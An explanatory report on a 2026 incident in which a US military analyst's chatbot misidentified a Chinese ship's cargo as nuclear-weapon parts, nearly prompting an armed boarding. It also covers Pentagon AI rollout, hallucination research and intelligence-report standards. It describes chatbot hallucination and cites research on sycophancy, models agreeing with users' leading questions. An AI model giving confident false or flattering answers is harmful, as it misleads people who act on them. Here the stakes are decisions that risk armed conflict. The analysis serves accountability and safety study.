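# The Chinese ship episode of 2026: an AI error in US intelligence and the risk of conflict with China

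## The war with Iran and the US military's use of chatbots in 2026

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East based on an intelligence report that its cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was false because the analyst who wrote it had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, and officials discovered the error only shortly before the planned boarding, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), who broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An armed boarding could have set off fighting between two nuclear powers, and one of CNN's sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war."

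### Some terms

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The relevant ones here are Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. All of them run on large language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. These models produce a lot of correct and useful material, but a model that lacks a fact can still produce a fluent, false statement in its place, which researchers call a hallucination. Hallucinations read just like true statements because the model produces both in the same way, so a user can catch one only by checking it against a source outside the conversation.

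A manifest lists a ship's cargo, often in short commercial descriptions, and it can take industry knowledge to tell what a particular valve or alloy is for. An interdiction is the stopping, boarding or diverting of a ship by military force or the threat of it. An intelligence report is a written finding that part of the military, or an intelligence agency, circulates for others to act on. Many recipients never see the raw intelligence behind it.

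US Special Operations Command, based in Tampa, Florida, oversees the units that carry out the military's hardest and most dangerous missions, according to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Its regional counterparts include Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, which accounts of the ship episode mention. These headquarters employ commandos as well as analysts, who study intelligence and write reports on it. One such analyst wrote the report on the Chinese ship.

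### The war and the search for ships

The war began on February 28, 2026, with a US campaign called Operation Epic Fury. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, starts its timeline of China's part in the conflict on that date. Israel and the United States had already heavily damaged Iran's nuclear and missile facilities during 12 days of fighting in June 2025. A ceasefire paused the new war in April 2026. Beijing said it had helped to broker the deal, and President Trump was due in China in early May for talks with President Xi Jinping. On April 21, Trump extended the truce hours before it was due to expire, while Pakistan was trying to arrange negotiations.

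US forces were blockading Iran despite the ceasefire, and in mid-April the blockade grew much wider. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that it would extend beyond Iranian waters and beyond the region controlled by US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. Forces elsewhere would pursue "any vessel attempting to provide material support to Iran," he said, pointing to operations in the Pacific in particular. Barrow (2026), in *U.S. forces board an oil tanker previously sanctioned for smuggling Iranian crude*, described the accompanying notice. In it the military claimed the right to board merchant ships and seize contraband "regardless of location," and defined contraband as any goods bound for an enemy that might be of use in armed conflict. That definition covers metals and electronics as well as weapons and oil, so enforcing the policy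 depends heavily on someone's judgment of what a particular cargo is.

Two cases from that week illustrate how the policy worked. On April 19 Trump announced that Marines had seized an Iranian-flagged cargo ship in the Gulf of Oman, after the Navy blew a hole in its engine room (Price, Magdy and Metz, 2026, *Trump says Marines have seized an Iranian-flagged cargo ship*). Two days later US forces boarded the tanker Tifani, which ship-tracking data placed in the Indian Ocean between Sri Lanka and Indonesia, thousands of miles from the fighting. The Pentagon called this a "right-of-visit" interdiction and described the tanker as stateless, although it was sailing under the flag of Botswana. The description matters because the law of the sea lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if there are good grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. Boarding a ship that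 plainly belongs to China would differ both legally and politically from boarding a stateless one.

The blockade nevertheless involved China almost immediately. Nikki Haley, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, wrote that the ship in the Gulf of Oman had been traveling from China to Iran and had links to shipments of chemicals for missiles. Trump then said that it held "a gift from China." Beijing denied this twice in two days, according to AFP in *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026). Earlier that month, Bertrand, Britzky and Cohen had reported for CNN in *US intelligence indicates China is preparing weapons shipment to Iran* that US intelligence expected China to deliver new air defense systems to Iran within weeks. Before the war, in December 2025, the Wall Street Journal had also reported that US operatives boarded a ship several hundred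 miles off Sri Lanka, confiscated Chinese cargo bound for Iran, and let the ship sail on. It was the first such interception in recent years to become public.

An officer who read that spring that a Chinese ship was carrying illicit cargo toward Iran therefore had decent reasons to believe it. Parts for a nuclear weapon would be far more serious than missile chemicals or air defense systems, so a claim about them needed better evidence. But the US already had the orders, legal theory and forces for boarding ships, so a false report could lead to an operation more easily than in peacetime.

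### Chatbots for three million people

The military had started giving chatbots to nearly its whole workforce less than three months before the war. On December 9, 2025, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, announced GenAI.mil in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*. Staff can use the website to access commercial AI models inside the department's own secure systems. Gemini was the first model available. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised that three million "employees, warfighters, and contractors" would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week.

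The service launched abruptly, with a pop-up on staff screens that showed a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI", and at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on DefenseScoop's reporting. A memo and videos from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that it was genuine. Hegseth also wrote in a letter to the force about the service, "I expect every member of the department to log in," according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

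A month later, Hegseth set out the policy behind the service in a six-page memo dated January 9, 2026, which ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. The department published it as the "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" (Department of War, 2026). The memo set up seven "pace-setting projects," each with one leader and monthly progress reports. Several concern combat, including work on drone swarms and other AI-enabled weapons, and on AI agents that help plan campaigns and carry them through to a strike. The sixth project, GenAI.mil, aimed to give the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff the leading models for work "at all classification levels."

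Much of the memo is about speed. New models were to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and vendors' ability to do this would be a main criterion in future purchases. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" would have the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers," along with contracting and hiring. Intelligence data was also to become available for use with AI within 30 days. The department would measure how much its people used AI systems and how this affected their missions, and base future funding mainly on those figures. The memo's most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth did not define alignment, which in AI research means how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend.

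GenAI.mil lagged behind these ambitions. The Department of War named Gemini and Grok as models for the service in the announcement that accompanied the strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. OpenAI announced on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that ChatGPT would join them. Neither Grok nor ChatGPT arrived until August 31, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that months of security testing took place between the plan and the launch, and that the approval covered only unclassified work. In March, Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, wrote in *Gemini for Government* that the company was offering Gemini to the department's three million people "for unclassified work," now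 with a tool for building their own AI agents. In the spring of 2026, then, soldiers and analysts could use Gemini on GenAI.mil, but not ChatGPT or Grok, and they were not permitted to enter classified information.

The military used other tools for classified work. Anthropic said that its model Claude was in use across the government's classified networks and that the department used it for intelligence analysis. The CBS News report *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cited two sources who confirmed that US forces had used Claude in the opening attack on Iran and were still using it, even though the administration had just banned it throughout the government. The ban resulted from a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted guarantees that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the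 department be free to use it for any lawful purpose. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified systems within hours of the break, and the department gave itself six months to phase Claude out. Special operations forces also had their own applications. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, told Congress in May that troops had used AI "bots" during the war to turn top secret intelligence into versions at the lower "secret" level within seconds, so that drone operators could have it.

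Several US officials told CNN that the military's AI efforts are decentralized and that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, according to the Jerusalem Post article *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The details above lend some support to this description. As a result, a person who receives a report from another headquarters may not know which model, if any, was used to prepare it, or what rules its author was supposed to follow.

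Use of the service kept growing after the spring. Harper (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had about half a million "power users" by late September. Graham (2026), citing a top Pentagon official, reported that it had more than 2 million users in one week.

### Speed and its critics

Officials who want to adopt AI quickly have a serious argument. The United States collects far more raw intelligence than its analysts can read, and a report that arrives after the ship has docked is of little use. Lyngaas wrote in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, for CNN, that the US military used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, and that tools such as Claude went through satellite and signals data much faster than people could, to flag possible targets for commanders. AI can also reduce the number of people needed. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center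 for Security and Emerging Technology studied an Army corps that used AI to direct artillery strikes and found that it matched the most efficient unit in recent US history with 2,000 fewer service members.

The other part of the argument is that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China or another adversary able to stay a step ahead, as officials told CNN (reproduced by Slashdot in *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026). If one side can find and strike targets in minutes and the other needs hours, the slower side may lose before its careful procedures can help. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, answered calls for a slowdown with the phrase "unilateral disarmament." There is even a safety argument for the 30-day rule for new models, since newer models tend to be more reliable and a department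 still using last year's model would keep making errors that a newer one might avoid.

Some critics doubt the premise about China. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, and Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Desmarais for the Euronews article *AI on the battlefield* that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military at all. This is a strong claim, but it offers little reassurance because China would be unlikely to publicize such work. Khlaaf's main objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that large language models can give unreliable or incorrect output and that the military deployed them before the wider research community thought they were ready. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objected that the military appeared to be testing these systems in live operations. CNN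 noted that analysts had long feared a country relying on poor or corrupted data could make a "catastrophic miscalculation."

Helen Toner, who leads the Georgetown center, thinks the public underrates the military's caution. She told the Associated Press that commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes not hitting the wrong target. Senior special operations officers also urged care that May.

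The two camps mostly agree about who should decide. Verdi described the usual arrangement, in which the AI system goes through the material and then "the humans interpret the outputs of the AI system and then act." The camps disagree about how much human review helps when people are in a hurry and the AI's answer sounds confident. Defense One (2026) reported in March on experiments at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in which people who worked with language models spent less and less time checking the results and followed the model's output even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers named this "cognitive surrender." Intelligence analysts may do better, since they are trained to doubt sources. Hegseth's published memo ordered benchmarks for a model's "objectivity," by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning, and set targets for how fast AI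 should spread, but it contained no rule about checking a chatbot's answer before acting on it.

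## The Chinese ship: what CNN's sources said happened

An analyst asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship and did not notice that its answer was wrong. The military began acting on the resulting intelligence report before anyone caught the error. This became public through a single CNN article by Lillis and Cohen on September 18, 2026, which cited unnamed people "familiar with the episode." Some of its claims came from four people and others from only one.

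### From the manifest to the intelligence report

The episode began with intelligence about the ship's manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which follows CNN's account closely, reports that the intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and that an analyst at Special Operations Command worked with it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes it as "related to the vessel's manifest," so the analyst may have had the manifest itself, or only an intercepted message about it or somebody's summary.

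CNN's account, as other outlets relayed it, does not explain why a headquarters in Hawaii had information about a ship in the Middle East, but a ship sailing from China to the Gulf would spend much of the voyage in waters that US forces in the Pacific watch. *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) reported that special operations forces had also gone after this kind of cargo in November 2025, when they boarded the ship in the Indian Ocean. They seized dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, which were later destroyed. US officials said the goods could go into conventional weapons and that the buyers were companies that supply Iran's missile program. An analyst in the same part of the military would have had good reason to look closely at a Chinese manifest a few months later.

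The analyst asked a chatbot about the intelligence. The exact question and the reason for picking this ship are not public. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the vessel "suspect." If the word is meant literally, someone already had doubts about the ship, and the chatbot's answer seemed to confirm them.

The chatbot then "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings," in CNN's words as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Open-source intelligence is information anyone can obtain, such as company websites and news reports. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The chatbot concluded from this mixture that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The passages other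 outlets quoted do not name a country, though most readers will assume the program was Iran's.

The mention of secret signals intelligence is the best clue to which chatbot the analyst used. In the spring of 2026, the rules limited GenAI.mil to unclassified work, so the analyst either used another system on a classified network or broke the rules by typing secret material into a program not cleared for it. A classified system seems more likely, because the phrase "in government holdings" suggests that the program could search government databases, which an ordinary public chatbot cannot do. But one phrase is weak evidence, and CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

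According to Ynet, a former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. This fits with what Anthropic and Google have said about their models running inside government systems. Learning that the program was a government tool would show who had approved it, and perhaps whether a record of the conversation still exists, but not that its underlying model was any more reliable.

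Accounts also differ slightly about the kind of mistake the chatbot made. CNN wrote that it "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying." The Maritime Executive called this a hallucination and wrote that the chatbot "made up a conclusion." The chatbot could have misjudged an item on the manifest, for example by taking an ordinary pump for part of a uranium plant, or it could have invented an item the manifest never listed. CNN's wording fits the first possibility better but doesn't rule out the second.

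The analyst accepted the answer, then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The report looked like any other and went out across the US military. It apparently carried no clear notice that a chatbot had helped write it, since officials discovered this only when they later examined the report more closely.

### The preparations and the late check

Lillis and Cohen wrote that the report "immediately set off alarm bells" and that the military began planning to intercept the ship. The passages of their article that Slashdot reproduced show how many sources they had for each part of what happened next.

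| What CNN reported | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military planes were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the preparations to board |
| Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found the chatbot's error | CNN's sentence gives no number |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

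The third row covers three people who gave details of forces getting ready. One described both the boarding party and the planes, a second described only the boarding party, and a third only the planes. CNN called the third person "another source familiar with the incident," who could be one of the original four or a fifth.

Several retellings made the sourcing look stronger than this. Ynet credited all four sources with both details. Menon, in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, and The Jerusalem Post attributed the planes to two other people, which would mean four people described the preparations.

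It is less clear how many sources described what the analyst did with the chatbot. Raw Story credited this to all four sources, while Schuler and Ynet credited it to CNN without giving a number. Four may be too many, because people who knew about the planes would not necessarily have known how the analyst used the chatbot.

The details of the preparations are also vague. "Preparing to board" could describe a team sitting in a helicopter or one still checking its equipment. The planes might have been carrying the boarding party or only monitoring the ship. CNN wrote that the check came "only just before the planned operation," which could mean minutes or most of a day. The sources clearly thought the operation was close, but an outsider cannot tell how many more approvals it needed.

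Officials then "dug deeper" into the report and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The operation did not go ahead. The Maritime Executive adds that the ship continued on its commercial voyage, which the other accounts do not mention.

The most important missing fact in the story may be why these officials looked again. CNN's description fits two explanations. Someone may always review the underlying intelligence before an armed boarding, in which case the military's procedures caught the error, although very late, and would probably catch the next one too. Or one officer may have happened to find the claim strange and asked where it came from, in which case a different officer might have let the boarding go ahead.

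### Two disagreements between the accounts

CNN wrote that "officials" found the error in a report "put together by a special operations command analyst." The Jerusalem Post reported that the analyst found it, but it was summarizing CNN, whose long sentence could easily be misread that way. Because the Post cited no source of its own on this point, this report follows CNN's version, which leaves open whether the analyst helped once the officials had started asking questions.

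The other disagreement is about where the analyst worked. Raw Story said it was Special Operations Command Pacific. Ynet and Menon said it was Special Operations Command, and that the intelligence came from the Pacific headquarters. Schuler and CNN also described a Special Operations Command analyst, but CNN didn't capitalize the full name, so it is less clear that it meant the headquarters in Tampa. The most likely explanation is that Raw Story confused the two headquarters.

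If Ynet and Menon are right, the material changed hands at least once before anyone entered it into the chatbot. The people in Hawaii who obtained the intelligence may have known things the analyst who wrote the report did not, such as what the cargo was or how reliable the information was. A phone call between the two offices might have settled the question, but there is no public information on whether anyone made one.

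### What is not public

CNN did not identify the ship, so outsiders cannot make the simplest check, which is to look up its movements in ship-tracking data, as reporters did with the tanker Tifani. It is also unclear what "Chinese" means here, because a ship can have a Chinese owner and fly another country's flag. The flag largely determines which government has to agree before a foreign navy may board.

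It was not the ship with the supposed "gift from China," since AFP described that one as Iranian-flagged and US forces did seize it.

CNN also gave no exact date. It placed the episode in the spring and "in the midst of the war with Iran," which could mean the weeks of heavy fighting or the ceasefire that followed. The military did not announce until mid-April that it would board ships carrying contraband anywhere in the world, so an earlier boarding might have needed a different legal justification. A boarding in late April or early May would have come just as Trump was preparing to meet Xi in Beijing. The reported location is only "the Middle East," and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN did not specify where the ship was heading.

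The public also doesn't know who ordered the operation or who called it off. Boarding a Chinese ship over nuclear parts seems like a decision for very senior people, possibly including the president, but that is a guess. If the plan had already reached them, several layers of staff had passed along the chatbot's claim without spotting the problem. If it had not, the plan may still have had another review ahead.

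Menon points out that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed any threat. This is slightly at odds with the source who called the report "entirely false." That person may have known what was on board and declined to say, or may have meant that the claim about nuclear components had no support once officials set aside the chatbot's answer. Either way, the cargo was not necessarily harmless. The US definition of contraband that spring included metals and electronics, so the ship could have been carrying goods that were covered by the blockade but had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The evidence shows only that the stated reason for the boarding was wrong.

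### How strong the evidence is

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment before it published, according to Schuler and Ynet. Raw Story wrote that they "declined to comment," which would mean they had replied. The news agency whose story The Straits Times carried also asked US Central Command about the episode and got no immediate reply.

This silence is weak evidence for CNN's account. If no such operation had existed, a spokesperson could easily have said so. But military press offices often refuse to discuss special operations or intelligence, whether a story is true or false, and here they had little time to respond.

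President Trump attacked CNN that same Friday. Menon's outlet, Gulf News, reported that he was banning CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House and accused them of reporting "fiction and lies." Trump gave no specifics, so his accusation does not amount to a denial of the ship episode.

The story spread quickly, but the coverage in the first few days added no independent evidence for it. Ynet, Schuler, Raw Story, Menon and The Maritime Executive, which published its account on September 21, all credited CNN for the facts and cited no sources of their own for them.

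CNN's account is more believable because four people agreed on its central claim, that the military planned to intercept the ship. It includes details that a vague rumor would probably lack, such as the analyst's second use of AI to format the report. CNN also admitted that it did not know what the cargo was or which chatbot was involved, gaps that reporters who wanted to exaggerate could have left out. The blockade and the boarding the previous November also make the story more believable.

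The main weakness is that nobody outside CNN can tell how independent the four sources are. Their agreement is strong evidence if they all took part in the operation, but it adds little to a single source's account if they all read the same internal memo. The phrase "familiar with the episode" could describe either group, or people who heard the story from a colleague.

Their motives are also unknown. Officials who talk to reporters about secret operations risk their careers, so they usually have a reason. Plausibly, they believe the military is adopting AI carelessly, which might lead them to choose the most alarming words available. The article also appeared less than a week before Xi's planned visit to Washington on September 24, where AI was expected to come up, according to The Jerusalem Post. Earlier that month, a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could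 escape human control. This context is a reason to trust the sources' factual claims more than their descriptions of how alarming the events were, though it doesn't suggest that they made anything up.

On this evidence, it is likely that a chatbot's error led to a false report and that the military planned to intercept a Chinese ship because of it. The boarding party and the planes are somewhat less certain, because each detail comes from two sources and one person is a source for both. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one person's opinion about what would have happened next, including how China would have reacted. That person may know a great deal about the US operation without being a good judge of China's reaction. CNN was more careful, saying only that an operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked" growing into an armed conflict.

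According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. The article gives no dates, numbers or consequences for them, so it doesn't show how often they happen. If the claim is true, the ship episode was unusual mainly for how far the error got, and there may be other false reports that nobody had a reason to examine so closely. The sources also said that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

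## How a chatbot's error can pass into an intelligence report

In the ship episode, a chatbot's false statement passed from an analyst's screen into a written report and then into plans for an armed boarding. Someone could have stopped it at every stage. CNN's sources described some of these stages but left gaps in others. The table separates what they described from what is unknown or only inferred from how language models and intelligence offices usually work.

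| Stage | What CNN's sources described | Unknown or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the manifest | The wording, and whether it mentioned nuclear weapons |
| Answer | The chatbot combined open-source material with intercepts and misidentified the cargo | Why it went wrong |
| Acceptance | The analyst did not notice the error | What the analyst checked, and how much time there was |
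| Drafting | The analyst used AI again to write a standard report | Whether the rewriting removed any signs of doubt |
| Release | The report went out across the military | Whether anyone reviewed it first |
| Use | The military planned an interception | How far readers relied on the report's official look |

Schuler thought the familiar format made a flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. That is plausible, because a chatbot can write a weak claim in the same confident, orderly prose as a strong one. Before chatbots, a badly supported report often looked hasty, which gave readers a reason to be careful.

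The accounts differ about whose mistake it was. In its summary, The Straits Times said an analyst mistook the cargo for nuclear components, while CNN blamed the chatbot. Both can be correct, since the chatbot produced the claim and the analyst passed it on as a finding. The Maritime Executive pointed out that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the work responsible for it.

### Three ways to get a cargo wrong

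The chatbot may have invented an item that was not on the manifest. This is the easiest error to catch, because anyone can compare the answer with the manifest line by line without knowing any nuclear engineering. If this happened, the analyst probably never made the comparison or never had the full manifest.

Alternatively, the chatbot may have misclassified a real item. Many goods have both civil and nuclear uses, including vacuum pumps, carbon fiber, pressure gauges and certain high-strength metals. Hospitals use triggered spark gaps, a type of fast electrical switch, in machines that break up kidney stones, but weapon designers can use the same switches to detonate a nuclear bomb. In 2003 a businessman in South Africa ordered 200 American-made spark gaps, supposedly for a hospital in Soweto, and sent the first batch on to Pakistan. The quantity was suspicious because a hospital needs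 only a handful. A manifest might list such an item without showing who will use it or for what.

People make this kind of mistake without AI too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the CIA judged that aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for ordinary rockets, and they were right. Comparing the CIA's claim with the shipping papers would not have exposed the error, because the papers did list aluminum tubes and the CIA was wrong about what they were for.

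A chatbot can also misidentify the buyer. If it matched a harmless trading company to a sanctioned one with a similar name, an ordinary pump could have looked like part of a weapons program. Nothing in the public account shows that this happened, but mixing open-source material with intercepts makes such an error possible.

The third possibility is that the wording of the question influenced the answer. "Could this part be for a nuclear weapon?" suggests an answer in a way that "What is this part used for?" does not, and for a dual-use item, "yes" may be technically true. Language models also tend to agree with their users, a tendency called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a user who suggested a wrong answer could lower a model's accuracy by as much as 27%. The models tested are now several generations old, and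 developers have worked on the problem since.

CNN's wording suggests that misclassification is the most likely of these errors. A leading question could still have contributed, because a model is easiest to sway when the item is ambiguous. Software that checks each claim against the manifest would catch an invented item, but only someone who knows the goods or the buyer would catch a misclassified one.

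### Why language models produce confident falsehoods

The best-known recent explanation is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and none gave the right year.

The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so unless the date appeared often enough in the text for the model to retain it, the model has to produce a plausible one.

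Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing writing with judging. A language model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so researchers can also use it as a judge, by counting a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a certain threshold. They then imagine testing this judge on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. A model that often fails the test must also produce errors when it writes:

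error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The ratio in the middle is usually tiny. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and only two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know." The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in its training text at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore state many false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

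For facts of this kind, the paper gives a rough way to predict the error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many others the model never saw. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often. The part numbers and small trading companies on a cargo manifest are more like the birthdays of little-known people, although the paper did not test such material.

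The second stage, post-training, is supposed to turn the text-imitating model into a reliable assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that it leaves many confident errors in place because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a model is 30% sure that a valve belongs in a uranium plant. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

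"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and deducting more points for mistakes when that threshold is higher. For a required confidence of *t*, a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At 90% this is nine points, so the guess about the valve would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or minus 6, on average, and the model would do better to say that it does not know. This scoring seems closer to what an analyst needs when an answer could lead to armed people boarding a ship.

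The part about pretraining rests on a mathematical proof that uses simplifying assumptions. The part about tests is an argument from incentives, and the paper includes no experiment comparing two versions of a model trained under the two scoring systems. The paper also rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know," would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

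A search tool helps because the model no longer depends on what it retained from training. But according to the paper, a model trained to guess will still tend to guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. Some questions also lack the information needed to answer them. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. A manifest that lists a pump but not its final user poses the same problem, and the right response would be to ask for more information.

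### Error rates when the documents are at hand

The chatbot in the ship episode was working with intelligence it had been given, so how often models misreport supplied documents matters more than how often they recall facts incorrectly. Published results vary widely with the task. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, asks models to summarize documents and uses another program to count summaries with unsupported claims. On its older set of mostly short texts, the best models in 2025 had error rates below 1%. On the longer and harder documents it introduced that November, several leading models had error rates above 10%.

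The BBC tested chatbots on a task closer to an analyst's work in *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025). It gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them 100 questions about the news, and had its journalists grade the answers. Among answers that cited BBC material, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the cited article. An analyst who did not open the cited articles could have missed these errors.

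The closest published parallel may be legal research, where professionals use AI tools that search a large private collection of documents. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them, meaning that the answer was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. A general-purpose model without the private collection did worse, so searching helped, but not enough to make checking unnecessary.

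These results show only that access to the right documents does not guarantee a correct answer about them. They do not measure the error rate of the analyst's chatbot. The BBC and the legal researchers tested models from 2024, newer models are generally more reliable, and lawyers' questions can be harder than reading a manifest. But cargo descriptions are short and ambiguous, and a conclusion about weapons requires several steps of reasoning beyond the text.

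Researchers also disagree about what to count as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework developed by Kalai and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Something like this is the right standard for an intelligence report. Officials could see that the evidence gave no support for nuclear components by comparing the claim with the evidence, even without knowing what was in the ship's hold. The analyst could have made the same comparison before writing anything.

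### The standards for an intelligence report

US intelligence agencies had rules for this kind of problem long before chatbots. The main ones are Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain they are and why, keep evidence separate from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. It also assigns percentages to words of probability, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%.

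Directive 206, on sourcing, requires analysts to cite the sources behind their main points in enough detail for a reader to find the originals, and to say what might make a source more or less reliable. A finding about the ship that followed both directives would have identified the specific manifest line or intercept that suggested a nuclear purpose, and mentioned civil uses for the same item. An analyst who tried to write this would probably have discovered that the evidence was missing.

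However, the directives may not have applied directly. They bind the 18 agencies of the intelligence community, which do not include a special operations headquarters, although many military analysts learn the same standards. They also govern finished analysis more strictly than quick reports that pass on new information. CNN's account does not make clear which kind of document this was, what sources it cited, or whether a supervisor reviewed it before release. Supervisors normally review finished analysis before release, but they may look only quickly at an urgent warning during a war, and a reviewer who reads for clarity and format will find little wrong with a chatbot's prose.

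Intelligence can also be checked later, when someone proposes to act on it. According to a Decoder article on the Iran war, US military strike planning includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The officials who found the error in the ship report may have been following a similar procedure.

Rules on disclosing the use of AI were less settled. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without adequately warning readers. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, so analysts may not have been following it in the spring of 2026. Even if they were, an analyst who asked a chatbot to interpret a real manifest could have argued that the result was not based solely on AI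 and so required no warning.

The Pentagon also had general principles for responsible AI, which Schuler summarized as requiring systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, with people exercising appropriate judgment. But an analyst cannot determine from a principle of traceability whether to open the original document before sending a report.

A few months before the episode, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once led the Pentagon's AI program Maven, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that national security leaders should at least require "explicit disclosure" of generative AI in any assessment that supports planning for nuclear weapons. He worried that material from an office with no nuclear role could shape such assessments without anyone labeling it. A confrontation between two nuclear powers over a nuclear cargo comes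 close to what he had in mind, although the ship episode was not about using nuclear weapons.

A label would have helped here, because officials seem to have become much more skeptical once they learned how the analyst had produced the report. Labels will help less if analysts use AI for spelling and formatting, because nearly every report will soon carry one. A more useful label would identify the claims that came from a model and show whether a person had checked each against the original. Directive 206 arguably requires nearly this already, since a chatbot's answer is not a source and an honest citation would have to point to the underlying evidence. For analysts who know the military's existing standards, enforcing those standards seems more important than writing new ones for AI. But GenAI.mil gave chatbots to millions of people who had never learned them.

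### How much people trust a machine's answer

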